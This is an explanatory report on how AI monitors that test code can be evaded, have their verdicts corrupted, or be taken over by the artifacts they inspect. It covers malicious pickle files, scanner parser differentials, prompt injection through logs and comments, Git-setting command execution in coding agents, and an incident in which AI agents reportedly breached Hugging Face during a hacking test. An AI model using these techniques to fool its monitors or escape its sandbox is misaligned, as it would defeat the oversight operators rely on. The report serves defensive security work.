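# AI monitors compromised by the files, code and outputs they test

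## What a testing monitor is and how the thing it inspects can attack it

An AI monitor is a system, usually a language model with some software around it, that checks the work or actions of another AI system and gives a verdict such as pass, flag or block. Companies use monitors because AI systems produce more code, and take more actions on computers, than people have time to check. By October 2025, OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) a day, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

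A testing monitor checks another system's work by opening the files, building the program, running it and examining the output. The system it checks is called the monitored agent. Many other monitors only read a summary of the work, a transcript of the agent's actions or the lines of code it changed, and decide from that.

Handling the work in this way exposes the monitor to attack. A malformed file can break the program that opens it, code can do anything the account running it is allowed to do, and text in a log can steer the language model that reads it. So whoever wrote the code may be able to rig the monitor's verdict, or take over the machine that inspects the code, without any prior access to the monitor.

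### Why monitors run code

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passive AI judges from active ones. A passive judge computes a verdict ŷ = J(x, C) using only x, the thing under evaluation, and C, the context supplied with it. An active judge works in steps. At step t, it uses what it has gathered so far, sₜ, to choose an action aₜ, such as opening a file or running a command. It then uses the result oₜ to update sₜ to sₜ₊₁. When it stops at step T, it derives the verdict from s_T. The advantage is that oₜ can include facts missing from x, such as whether the program runs or what the database now contains.

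*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows why those facts matter. A coding agent had to make one kind of database lookup in the Django web framework reject any value other than true or false. It added a check that the value equals Python's True or False, and wrote a test for it. The change is in the right place and reads well. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so 1 still gets through and the project's official test still fails.

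Reviewers who see only the changed lines tend to miss required behaviour that a patch leaves out. In Guo and colleagues' development set, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, accepted all nine patches with such omissions. The researchers then gave six reviewing models the official test results instead of organised but unchecked notes about each patch. Five of the six got better at both catching bad patches and accepting good ones, and two sorted all 122 held-out cases correctly. These results are an upper bound, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, because the same tests had defined which patches counted as bad. They show that a weak model can use a decisive test result when it has one. A monitor in service usually has to write its own tests, which provide much weaker evidence. Rejecting a patch was right 82% of the time when a generated test failed on the patched code, but when a generated test passed,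 the patch was correct only 30% of the time.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by having the same model judge the same work with and without tools. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises a judge both for missing successes and for passing failures. Access to tools and the live environment raised GPT-5-mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The tasks were web research, file and database work, and office software, so the numbers don't transfer directly to code review. But at OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues also found that a GPT-5 reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole repository and permission to run code.

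In practice, reviewers use that permission sparingly. The code-review agents in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) spent about three quarters of their turns reading and searching, and 8% running code. In one task from the browser-automation project Selenium, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the summary of the change both described behaviour that the code lacked.

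Gathering better evidence also exposes an active judge to more risk. You et al. list prompt injection (text that a language model reads as material and treats as an instruction), misuse of tools and unintended side effects among the open problems of active judges. The risk arises because each observation, oₜ in their notation, comes from files and programs that the monitored agent wrote or influenced. A passive judge is exposed to that influence once, in the material it receives at the start, while an active judge is exposed at every step and chooses its next action based on what it has just observed.

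### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose a company's coding agent hands over its finished work as repositories, which are folders of code with their history. For each one, a monitor opens the files, installs the libraries the project needs, builds the program and runs its tests. Then it reads the output, gives a verdict and moves on to the next repository.

Products roughly like this exist. The quality-assurance agent in OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) reads a proposed change, installs the project's dependencies and builds the project. It then tests the changed behaviour as a user would, by starting servers, opening browsers and running commands, and posts a report with a verdict. For an experiment in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) built a similar reviewer that could read files, run commands and write its own tests. It ran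 in a fresh container (an isolated software environment) whose only outside connection was to the company hosting the language model.

Five terms from software security and testing are needed to describe what can go wrong here.

An *artifact* is anything the monitored agent produces or supplies that the monitor handles. Artifacts include the repository and everything in it, including source code, images, build settings and tests. They also include the log that the program writes while it runs. People forget the log because it appears on the monitor's screen and looks like the monitor's own record.

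The *test harness* is the software that sets up a test, runs the code under test, and collects and scores the result. In the example, the company owns the harness, but the harness runs the agent's code, often on the same machine and sometimes inside the same running program.

A *privilege* is something a program is allowed to do, such as read a secret or write to a repository. The monitor needs privileges to read the code, post its verdict and, normally, use a key to call a language model. Programs that the monitor starts generally inherit its privileges unless someone removes them.

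A *sandbox* is an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change or contact. By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit files in one designated folder and run local commands, but cannot access the network. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a second agent that approves or refuses requests to go beyond those limits. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the second agent, which refused 7. They warn that this arrangement is not a guarantee, because attackers in their own trials had misled the second agent into approving commands.

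The *trust boundary* separates the components whose behaviour the operator controls from the inputs that someone else controls. In the company example, it runs between the harness and the repository. Nearly every step of the inspection carries something across it, and the monitor can't avoid this because it has to take in material from the repository to inspect it.

### How data becomes control

Material can safely cross a trust boundary as long as the monitor treats it only as data to inspect. It becomes dangerous when a component treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes several well-known types of security flaw to confusing data with instructions. In a buffer overflow, for example, input spills into memory that controls a program, and in SQL injection, text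 typed into a web form becomes a database command. A testing monitor can make the same mistake in a parser, while running code, or in its language model.

A parser is a program that turns the bytes of a file into something structured, such as an image, a list of archive contents, or a syntax tree. If its programmers made a mistake, a file in a form they didn't plan for can corrupt the parser's memory. An attacker who knows about the mistake can design a file so that the corruption does something useful to him, and the monitor only has to open that file to trigger the attack. These flaws are ordinary programming mistakes, and a programmer who finds one can fix it.

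Code that the monitor runs can attack it without exploiting a mistake, because running someone's code always gives that code some control, though the amount varies. The tests in the example are code, but so are installation scripts and many build settings, so the agent's code may be running well before the monitor reaches the step called "run the tests". No patch can remove this risk, because the monitor is supposed to run the code. The operator can only restrict what the code reaches, which is what sandboxes are for.

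The third channel, which older inspection software lacked, is text that a language model follows as instructions. The model receives the operator's instructions and the artifact's contents as one stream of text. In David C's example, a recruiting system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. Databases solve their version of this problem with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it, and David C thinks it quite possible that no complete cure will ever exist. He advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" (a deputy is a program that uses its privileges on others' behalf) and limiting what it can do once confused.

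| Step of the inspection | What the artifact contributes | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the files | Source code, documents, images, archives | Parser, text |
| Installing and building | Installation scripts, build settings | Execution |
| Running the tests | The program, often the tests as well | Execution |
| Reading the output | Logs, error messages, result files | Text, parser |
| Starting the next repository | Whatever the last run left behind | Any of them |

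### Evasion, verdict corruption and takeover

Attacks through these channels can have three outcomes, which call for different repairs. In *evasion*, the artifact hides its harm, and an otherwise intact monitor misses it. In *verdict corruption*, the artifact interferes with the checking process, so the verdict no longer reflects what the monitor checked. In *takeover*, the artifact makes the monitor or its machine perform actions chosen by the artifact's author.

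The first case is evasion, in which a monitor passes a repository that contains a well-hidden bug. The files open normally, the tests run and the log is truthful, but none of the tests touches the faulty line. At present, bugs very often get past AI reviewers without anyone trying to hide them. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches at three levels of effort each, for 810 reviews in all. Coding agents had written the patches, and nobody had designed them to deceive, yet every combination of model and effort accepted at least 45% of the wrong ones. This figure may somewhat overstate the miss rate, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the deciding test checked. Any claim that an attack got something past a monitor has to be compared with a miss rate like this one.

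Suppose a program prints "all tests passed" when they didn't. Whether this corrupts the verdict depends on how the harness gets the result. If the harness searches the printed output for that sentence, it will record a pass even if the tests failed or never started. A more capable model reading the same log would do no better, because the log is false. If the harness gets the result through a channel the program can't write to, the sentence has no effect. So one can't classify the artifact without knowing how the harness works. The weakness is that the code under test can write to the place where the harness looks for the result, and the fix is to keep the result somewhere that code can't write.

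The Selenium comment from earlier is a borderline case between evasion and corruption. It was a false statement in the artifact, and it influenced the verdict. Calling every such influence corruption would be too broad, because any misleading variable name would qualify. A workable distinction is that evasion occurs when the monitor treats the statement as evidence about the code and misjudges it, while corruption occurs when the text displaces the operator's instructions about how to judge. With a language model, it will sometimes be impossible to tell from the outside which of these happened.

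Finally, a file might make the monitor send out a password. This is takeover, whichever channel the file used, even though the monitor's verdict may be correct. The monitor could send the password and then reject the repository for good reasons, and an operator who measures only how often its verdicts are right would find nothing wrong. The operator could prevent this by keeping passwords out of the monitor's reach or giving it no way to send them anywhere, but better tests or an accurate log wouldn't help.

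An attacker who takes over the machine that writes the verdict can usually change the verdict too. Corrupting a verdict doesn't give the attacker control of the machine, though. A forged line in a log only gets the repository past the monitor.

### Two cases from before AI monitors

These attacks are older than language models. Antivirus scanners, mail filters and forensic tools all open files made by hostile people, and security researchers have long used such files to attack the tools.

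In 2015 Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich, of Google's security research team Project Zero, examined an appliance from the security company FireEye. Companies install these devices where their internal network meets the internet. The device receives a copy of the traffic, extracts every file and scans it for malicious software. Ormandy (2015) reports that the device ran files inside instrumented virtual machines and watched them, and that it also examined files without running them, using helper programs for the different formats.

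The flaw was in the part of FireEye's appliance that was meant to examine programs without running them. For Java programs, it used an open-source decompiler, a tool that turns compiled code back into readable code. Some programs disguise the text they contain, and the decompiler undid the disguise by executing pieces of the program it was analysing. Hostile code therefore ran outside the place FireEye had provided for it.

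In their laboratory, the researchers could run commands on the appliance just by transferring a file past it. An attacker would only have had to send an email, and the recipient would not have had to open it. The commands ran under an account that could already see sensitive traffic, and a second flaw gave complete control of the appliance, which Ormandy calls "one of the most privileged machines on the network". FireEye sent customers temporary protections within hours and repaired the first flaw within two days, but asked for more time to repair the second. In the terms above, this was a takeover through execution, although anyone reading a diagram of the appliance would have expected any trouble from that component to come from parsing.

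The second case is closer to the worry about verdicts. The Israeli company Cellebrite sells software that police forces use to copy a phone's contents and turn them into a searchable report, often for use as evidence in court. In April 2021 the makers of the messaging app Signal published an attack on it. *Exploiting vulnerabilities in Cellebrite UFED and Physical Analyzer from an app's perspective* (moxie0, 2021) observes that nearly all of Cellebrite's code exists to parse data that the apps on the phone control, yet the software lacked standard defences against malformed input. For instance, it included media-handling components from 2012 that had missed more than a hundred security updates.

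According to moxie0 (Moxie Marlinspike, Signal's creator), a specially formatted file in any app on a phone could run code on the Cellebrite machine that scanned the phone. That code could alter the machine's reports on that phone, on every phone it had scanned before and on every phone it scanned afterwards, without leaving changed timestamps or failed checksums (stored values that reveal whether a file has changed). In the running example, one repository would rewrite the verdicts on last week's repositories and next week's.

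Signal publicly demonstrated less than this. Its video shows a file making the Cellebrite machine display a message box, which is good evidence that the file could run code. Code running on the machine that stores the reports could plausibly alter them, but the post claims without demonstrating that it could rewrite past and future reports undetectably. Signal also had a motive, since Cellebrite had recently announced that its software could read Signal's data. Signal offered Cellebrite the details only if Cellebrite would disclose the flaws it exploits in other companies' products.

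*I Have a Lot to Say About Signal's Cellebrite Hack* (Pfefferkorn, 2021) gives the most useful outside assessment, though Pfefferkorn discloses that she had once consulted for Signal. Within days, Cellebrite released an update that limited which of its products could carry out one kind of iPhone extraction. It told customers that it had found no case of the flaw being exploited in real use, but Pfefferkorn notes that it didn't explain how it knew. One customer thought the update reduced the exposure without fixing the fault. A defence lawyer in West Virginia cited Signal's post in asking for a new trial. Pfefferkorn expected such motions mostly to fail, because a speculative possibility that a report had changed would not persuade a judge. She thought prosecutors could probably rebut the accusation in a given case, partly because several other companies sell such tools. The operator of an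 AI monitor is in a comparable position only if the original repository still exists, unaltered, and a second monitor without the first one's flaws is available to examine it.

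## Files that exploit or mislead inspection tools

The company's monitor starts by opening files. Most of a repository is source code, which does nothing until it is run. But if a coding agent has trained a classifier or adapted a language model, it will also hand over a file containing the trained model, and the monitor may run the agent's code by loading that file.

Programs save objects as bytes and later rebuild them, a step called *deserialization*. In some file formats, rebuilding the object involves running code. The most important of these formats is pickle, which comes with Python. PyTorch, the main library for building AI models, has long used pickle to save them. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the more popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained a pickled model, and 29 of the 100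 most downloaded models came only as pickles. The share may have changed since then.

### Pickle is a small programming language

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a simple machine inside Python. The machine keeps a stack, a pile of values that instructions add to or take from at the top. Some instructions put a number or a piece of text on the stack. Others look up a function by name in the installed Python libraries and put it on the stack. Another instruction takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. When the machine reaches the stop instruction, whatever is on top of the stack is the finished object.

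The format is flexible because a pickle can call functions. To rebuild a date, for example, it can look up the function that makes dates and call it with a year, a month and a day. Any Python class can specify which function rebuilds its objects, so pickle can store almost anything. But the machine doesn't check what kind of function a file names, so it will also call one that runs operating-system commands. Researchers have been publicising this danger since 2011, according to Kellas and colleagues.

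The machine that loads a pickle file runs each instruction as it reads it, without first checking the rest of the file. If the 500th instruction is invalid, the machine has already run the first 499 before it reports an error. A monitor that sees only the loading error might reasonably assume that nothing happened. The security company ReversingLabs tested this with a harmless pickle that created a text file on disk, and with a copy that differed by one byte near the end. Loading the damaged copy produced an error but still created the text file.

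### Judging a pickle without loading it

A scanner tries to detect whether a pickle is dangerous without running it. It reads the instructions, works out which functions they would look up, and compares those with a list. The best-known scanner, an open-source tool called picklescan, uses a blocklist of functions known to be dangerous. Hugging Face runs it on the models people upload.

Let L(f) be everything the loader will do with a file f, and S(f) everything the scanner sees in it. The scanner's approval protects the loader only if two things hold:

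- L(f) ⊆ S(f), so that the loader does nothing the scanner has missed.
- The scanner judges every item in S(f) correctly.

JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) states the first condition more strictly, requiring picklescan to interpret files exactly as PyTorch would. A scanner can safely read more than the loader does, but it will then raise some false alarms.

The first condition is hard to meet because the scanner and the loader are separate programs, and a model file has several layers. A PyTorch file is normally a ZIP archive containing one or more pickles. The scanner has to unpack the archive, identify the pickles, follow the instructions in each and reconstruct the function names. At any of these steps, the two programs can read the file differently, so that the scanner checks something other than what the loader loads. This is called a *parser differential*. Loaders tend to be lenient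 because users want slightly damaged files to open. If the scanner relies on stricter code, it may fail to read a file that the loader will accept.

L(f) also includes whatever the called functions do. Kellas and colleagues looked at nine malicious models that another scanner, ModelScan, had passed. Three of them used a permitted function to load additional hostile material while running, and reading the original file could not have revealed what that material was.

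### The picklescan record

In February 2025, ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that contained code to connect to a fixed internet address and let someone there control the machine that loaded the model. Hugging Face's scanning had not marked either model as unsafe, probably because their author had compressed them in an unusual archive format. That format also stopped PyTorch's standard loading function from opening them, which made them less dangerous. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI and thought the models looked like a trial of it.

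The pickles inside were also broken, at a point shortly after the hostile instructions. When ReversingLabs ran picklescan on a damaged file of its own, the scanner reported an error but didn't flag the dangerous function near the start. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before looking for harmful content, but the loader doesn't make that check. Hugging Face removed the two models within a day of hearing about them and changed picklescan to detect threats in broken files.

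Researchers disclosed many more flaws in picklescan that year. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* describes four and JFrog describes three. OSV's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes another, which was a counting mistake. For one kind of instruction, the scanner has to search back through the earlier instructions for the names of a library and a function. The search skipped the first position in the file, so if one of the names was there, the scanner found only the other and stopped with an error. ModelScan had the same mistake, so running both scanners would have given no extra protection against this flaw.

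| Reported by | What picklescan assumed | Why that was wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReversingLabs | A file must be valid before a search for threats is useful | The loader runs instructions before it reaches the damage | Scanner now recognises threats in broken files |
| Sonatype | The blocklist covers the functions that lead to code execution | It lacked one that can install software | Version 0.0.23 |
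| Sonatype | A file's extension shows whether it is a pickle | PyTorch also loads pickles with other extensions | Version 0.0.23 |
| Sonatype | An archive's two records of a file name agree | The scanner stopped at a mismatch that PyTorch tolerates | Version 0.0.23 |
| Sonatype | An archive's header settings are accurate | PyTorch loads the contents even when they are not | Version 0.0.23 |
| OSV | Names never occupy the first position | They can | Version 0.0.27 |
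| JFrog | The extension shows which parser to use | PyTorch goes by the contents | Version 0.0.31 |
| JFrog | An archive's checksums match its contents | The scanner stopped at a mismatch that PyTorch ignores | Version 0.0.31 |
| JFrog | Dangerous libraries appear under the exact names on the list | Parts of a listed library have longer names, which got a milder warning | Version 0.0.31 |

Seven of the nine flaws in the table are parser differentials, and the other two concern the blocklist or how the scanner matched names against it. In five, the scanner stopped with an error, which is harmful only if someone treats an unfinished scan as a clean one. JFrog advises removing any model whose scan fails for any reason.

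The maintainer fixed the flaws researchers reported, and both companies praise his speed. But each fix removed only one disagreement between picklescan and the software that loads the files, and the two still interpret files separately. Picklescan's reliance on file extensions caused one of the flaws Sonatype found and later, in a different part of the program, one of those JFrog found. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) counts 22 ways of loading pickled models across five frameworks, 19 of which existing scanners missed entirely. GitLab's *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (2026) records another disagreement from February 2026. PyTorch files contain a number that identifies the format, and picklescan looked for it by reading the file's instructions, while PyTorch obtained it by running them.

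It's much less clear how often attackers have actually used flaws like these. For their tests, Kellas and colleagues collected 82 malicious models and pickle files that earlier scans had found on Hugging Face, which hosted more than 1.8 million models at the time. That is a small number, but the scans may have missed other malicious files.

### Blocklists and allowlists

Even a scanner that reads every file perfectly needs a way to tell which functions are dangerous. If it uses a blocklist, an attacker needs only one harmful function, from anywhere in Python or its add-on libraries, that the list omits. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-456* (2026) describes a standard Python function that picklescan did not block and that can fetch any other function, including all the blocked ones, so this one omission defeated the entire list. Another 2026 advisory, on the security company Corgea's site, lists several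 more gaps in picklescan's February release and calls the blocklist approach "fundamentally flawed".

An allowlist permits only functions that somebody has examined, and refuses the rest. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* describes one for Fickling, the security company's tool for analysing pickles. A function or class gets onto the list only if it meets four conditions:

- It cannot run code or lead to code running.
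- It cannot read or change the attributes or items of other objects.
- It cannot import other objects or get hold of ones already loaded.
- It cannot start another round of deserialization, even indirectly.

Trail of Bits examined 3,000 pickle files from the most popular repositories on Hugging Face to find out which functions legitimate models need. Most of the files used the same few functions, so a short list was enough to cover most of them.

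Fickling can also enforce this list during loading. It replaces Python's normal pickle loader with its own, which checks every function the file references and stops at the first one that isn't on the list. This removes the usual source of parser differentials, because the same program checks and loads the file. PyTorch has a similar restricted loader, which has been the default since version 2.6.

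In Trail of Bits' own benchmark, Fickling caught 100% of malicious files and passed 99% of clean ones. I wouldn't trust either figure for other files without more testing.

 

Trail of Bits made the malicious files by inserting hostile code into clean ones, which came from the same site as the examples for the list. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports a very different result. Fickling's general safety analysis flagged 2,834 of 3,000 popular and apparently harmless models. That test may not have used the mode that Trail of Bits measured, which would explain much of the gap, but an operator who picked the wrong mode would reject nearly everything.

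An allowlist also fails if its check doesn't run. In July 2026 Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published *CVE-2026-14535* (2026), on a flaw of this kind in Fickling's static analysis, the mode that examines a file before loading it. One check looked for known dangerous imports and added each import it examined to a shared record. The allowlist check ran next, found every import already in the record, and skipped them all. Each check worked properly by itself, but together they left Fickling with only its blocklist, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-22609* (2026) had shown in January to be incomplete. The flaw affected versions up to 0.1.11, and INCIBE refers users to version 0.1.12. A test that used only functions on the blocklist would not have revealed the problem, because Fickling would still have caught every one. Testing an allowlist requires a harmless function that is on neither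 list, which the tool should refuse.

### What a strict allowlist costs

The usual complaint about allowlists is that they reject legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues measured this by comparing four tools on 252 legitimate models and 84 malicious ones. One was their own tool, PickleBall, which analyzes the source code of the library that made a model to work out which functions such a model could need.

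| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Legitimate models rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Reads the file and applies a blocklist | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches for a few suspicious system calls | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Applies one fixed allowlist during loading | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Applies an allowlist made for each library during loading | 0 | 51 |

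Running a file to see what it does can still miss malicious behavior. ModelTracer ran the malicious models but didn't flag reading or writing files, so it missed the models that did only that.

PyTorch's loader rejected 38% of the legitimate models here, but that figure depends heavily on the choice of models. All 95 rejections came from four libraries for language, audio and image work, which store their own kinds of objects in their files. The loader accepted every model from the other twelve libraries. In a separate sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles, 15.4% contained a model the loader would reject. It rejected 54 (1.8%) of Pradhan and colleagues' 3,000 text-generation models. A company could estimate its own rejection rate by running the loader on the models it already uses.

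JFrog prefers a well-maintained blocklist, arguing that strict allowlists slow people down and tempt them to switch off the protection. JFrog sells a scanning service, but it's right about the temptation. For example, the language library flair turns off PyTorch's restricted loader because its models won't load otherwise, so anyone who follows its instructions loses the protection without choosing to.

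That argument is much stronger for a public site than for the company in the running example. Hugging Face has to accept models from millions of strangers who use many different libraries. The company can tell its coding agent which format to use and reject anything else. Having to ask the agent again after wrongly rejecting a model is a smaller problem than accepting one that might compromise the monitor.

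Zero misses out of 84 does not prove safety, because nobody had designed those models to get past an allowlist. Kellas and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could combine permitted functions into something harmful. They also assume that the library code behind each permitted name is trustworthy, which during an inspection depends on what the monitor has installed.

### When a file takes over the tool

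When a file fools a scanner, the only immediate effect is a wrong verdict, and the hostile code hasn't run yet. This is evasion if the harmful function was missing from the blocklist, but it is closer to verdict corruption if the file crashed the scanner and the system recorded a pass. The hostile code runs when another program loads the file. In an inspection, that program may well be the testing monitor, which loads the file because the scanner passed it.

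A malicious file can immediately compromise a tool that has to load it. HiddenLayer, another security company, demonstrated this in February 2024 on a service meant to make models safer. Hugging Face had developed safetensors, a format that stores a model's numbers and no executable code, and offered a bot that converted existing models to it. Anyone could enter the name of any public repository, and the bot would load the PyTorch file, save the numbers in the new format and propose the new file to the repository's owner.

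HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* reports that the conversion bot loaded files with PyTorch's ordinary loader, without restrictions, so a model submitted for conversion could run code inside the converter. The converter refused a job if the old and new files differed in size by more than 1%, but this check ran after loading and in the same program, and the researchers' model disabled it. The researchers then made the live service contact a web address they controlled, which showed that code in a model could send information out.

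That code could access the key that let the bot propose changes under its official name. With the key, an attacker could have proposed altered models to any repository on the site. Many owners would have accepted them, since the bot had already made more than 42,000 contributions, some of them accepted by organisations including Google and Microsoft. HiddenLayer says it did not take the key. It also found that changes to a running converter could persist into later jobs, so one hostile model might corrupt the models of everyone who used the service afterwards. The evidence for this second finding is weaker, because HiddenLayer established it on a copy it had built to resemble the service.

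The bot was a *confused deputy*, meaning that it used its own privileges on an attacker's behalf. A better blocklist would have helped only until somebody found a gap in it. A more durable fix is to load the file in a separate program that has no key or network connection and returns only the numbers. HiddenLayer similarly warns against running arbitrary code in the same application that provides the service.

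The danger was already known. A year earlier, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), a review of the safetensors library for the research group EleutherAI, had listed code execution in the PyTorch conversion tool among its findings. By the time of HiddenLayer's report, the command-line version of the tool displayed a safety warning that the user had to dismiss, but the web service ran the same loading code without one.

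Like pickle files, models saved with Keras, another library for building models, can take over the program that loads them. Keras lets developers include a "Lambda layer", which wraps any function they like as part of the model. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) explains that loading a saved model with such a layer could run whatever function its author had put there. Keras versions after 2.13 require the program that loads the model to define the function. This takes the code out of the model file, but it doesn't protect a monitor that also runs the loading script supplied with the model.

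GGUF, a format designed for loading language models quickly, has no comparable feature, and Kellas and colleagues know of no dangerous operations in it. The remaining danger is in the parser, which, as with any binary format, has to read lengths and counts from the file. If it reserves memory without checking them, a malformed file can overwrite memory used for something else.

### What remains if models contain only numbers

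Safetensors, a newer format, largely solves this problem for the weights themselves. A safetensors file has no instruction for calling a function, so a scanner doesn't need to identify harmful functions. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 all released them in this format. The company in the example should insist on safetensors if it can.

Two programs can still read the same safetensors file differently. The file begins with a description of its contents in JSON, a common text format, and Trail of Bits warned in a 2023 review that loose rules for this description could lead to such differences, known as parser differentials. JSON's rules don't specify what a program should do if the same name appears twice, so one program might use the first entry and another the last. A monitor could then test different model weights from the ones the company later deploys. This is much less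 dangerous than a file that can run arbitrary code, and programs can prevent it by rejecting ambiguous files.

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 95.7% of adoptions had come through Hugging Face's conversion tool, and that 98.7% of repositories kept their old PyTorch files after converting to safetensors. So a repository can offer a safe format while a monitor's code loads the old pickle file beside it. New models can also include pickles. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. A monitor that checks only the weights would miss this file.

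A model or dataset may also come with Python code and configuration files that control how a program loads it, and restrictions on the weights don't apply to these files. In July 2026 an attacker used this route to break into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the system that processed datasets: a loader that accepted code from outside, and a configuration file in which the system treated part of the text as a template to execute. The attacker ran code on one processing machine, then gained control of the underlying server, collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

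A later timeline from Hugging Face changed the account of the first step. According to a summary by the software company Elastic, the attacker first used a feature of HDF5, a format for numerical data, to read files on the processing machine. An HDF5 file can specify that its data is stored elsewhere, and the loader read from the location given in the file. This step required no executable code. Even a format that contains only numbers can be dangerous if it lets a file's author choose where the loader looks for them.

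Hugging Face closed the routes the attacker had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. It found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but did not say whose system it was. OpenAI later concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that the attackers were probably its own agents, which had been taking part in a test of their hacking abilities.

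## Hostile code that runs when a monitor installs, configures or builds a project

After opening the files, the company's monitor has to prepare the project for testing. It finds out what changed, checks the code for obvious mistakes, downloads the libraries the project uses and builds the program. These steps can be risky because most development tools let a project supply its own instructions for them, and many of those instructions are commands.

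Development tools run code from a project for good reasons. A library written partly in C often has to be compiled on the user's machine, so package managers (programs that download and install libraries) let a library include an install script. A team may have its own style rules and want them loaded by its linter, a program that looks for mistakes and bad style. The designers of these tools assumed that the people running them trusted the project, usually because they were working on it. But a monitor runs the same tools on a project because nobody knows yet whether the project can be trusted.

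Suppose this week's repository is a JavaScript web application with one component written in Rust. The coding agent that wrote it can choose what runs at every step below, and only the last step looks like testing.

| What the monitor does | What the repository's author controls | What can run |
|---|---|---|
| Asks Git, the version-control program, what changed | Git settings stored in the folder | A command named in the settings |
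| Opens the project in a coding agent | The agent's settings for that project | A helper program |
| Runs a linter | The linter's configuration file | An extension kept in the repository |
| Installs libraries | The list of libraries and the project's own install scripts | Those scripts, and code by the libraries' authors |
| Builds the program | Build scripts and compiler plug-ins | Either, during compilation |
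| Writes and runs a small test | The functions that the test calls | Those functions |

Hostile code in the Rust component can run before the component has finished compiling. A Rust package can include a build script, which the build tool runs before compiling the package. It can also include macros, which are pieces of code that write other code, and the compiler runs some of these while it compiles the program. So a monitor can run the author's code just by checking whether the component compiles.

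The second row matters if the monitor is itself built on a coding agent. Datadog Security Labs found that a project's settings for Codex can define a local helper program, which Codex starts when someone opens the project, whether or not anyone uses it. Such helpers are called MCP servers. The security company Ox Security found code that ran on installation or loading in 16% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026. (Repositories can also contain instruction files for AI agents, but those work on the model's reading and don't need to start a program.)

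### Asking Git what changed

Git keeps each repository's local settings in a file inside the repository's folder, and some of these settings hold commands. One setting specifies a helper program that identifies changed files, which speeds up work on large projects. Git runs this program during ordinary requests, such as showing the state of the folder or listing changes.

In September 2026 the security company Manifold Security published eight flaws in seven coding agents, all caused by settings like this, under the name GitSpawn. Heaton (2026) explains in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* that coding agents make these requests to Git as soon as they start. The repository's command therefore ran outside the agent's sandbox, without anyone's approval. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it ran before the user had said whether they trusted the folder, and in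 Qwen Code it ran before the user had logged in.

Microsoft closed the same hole in its code editor VS Code in 2021, according to *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026). The software company Sonar found it in Claude Code in April 2026. Anthropic fixed it, but it came back in June, and a second route was still open on 1 September. Five of Manifold's eight reports were duplicates, so the flaws weren't hard to find. Claude Code's main flaw and those in Cursor and Goose had patches by the time Manifold published. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* lists Codex among the agents still exposed, although OpenAI published three advisories about the same kind of flaw that day.

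On 2 October, GitLab (2026) described a related flaw, ConfigPoisoning, in DeepSeek-Reasonix Studio, a desktop program for people who work with AI coding assistants. When a developer viewed a diff, which shows what has changed in a file, a command specified in the repository ran twice, once for each side of the comparison.

The program's developers knew about the general danger. They had closed four settings that can run commands, and had named a fifth in a code comment but left it open. This fifth setting defines filters, small programs that transform a file's contents before Git compares them. The developers could switch off the other four by name because those names are fixed, but a repository's author can give a filter any name, so no fixed list can cover them all. A separate file in the repository assigns filters to files. Picklescan's blocklist has a similar weakness, but the problem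 is worse here because the attacker can invent the name that the list would need to include.

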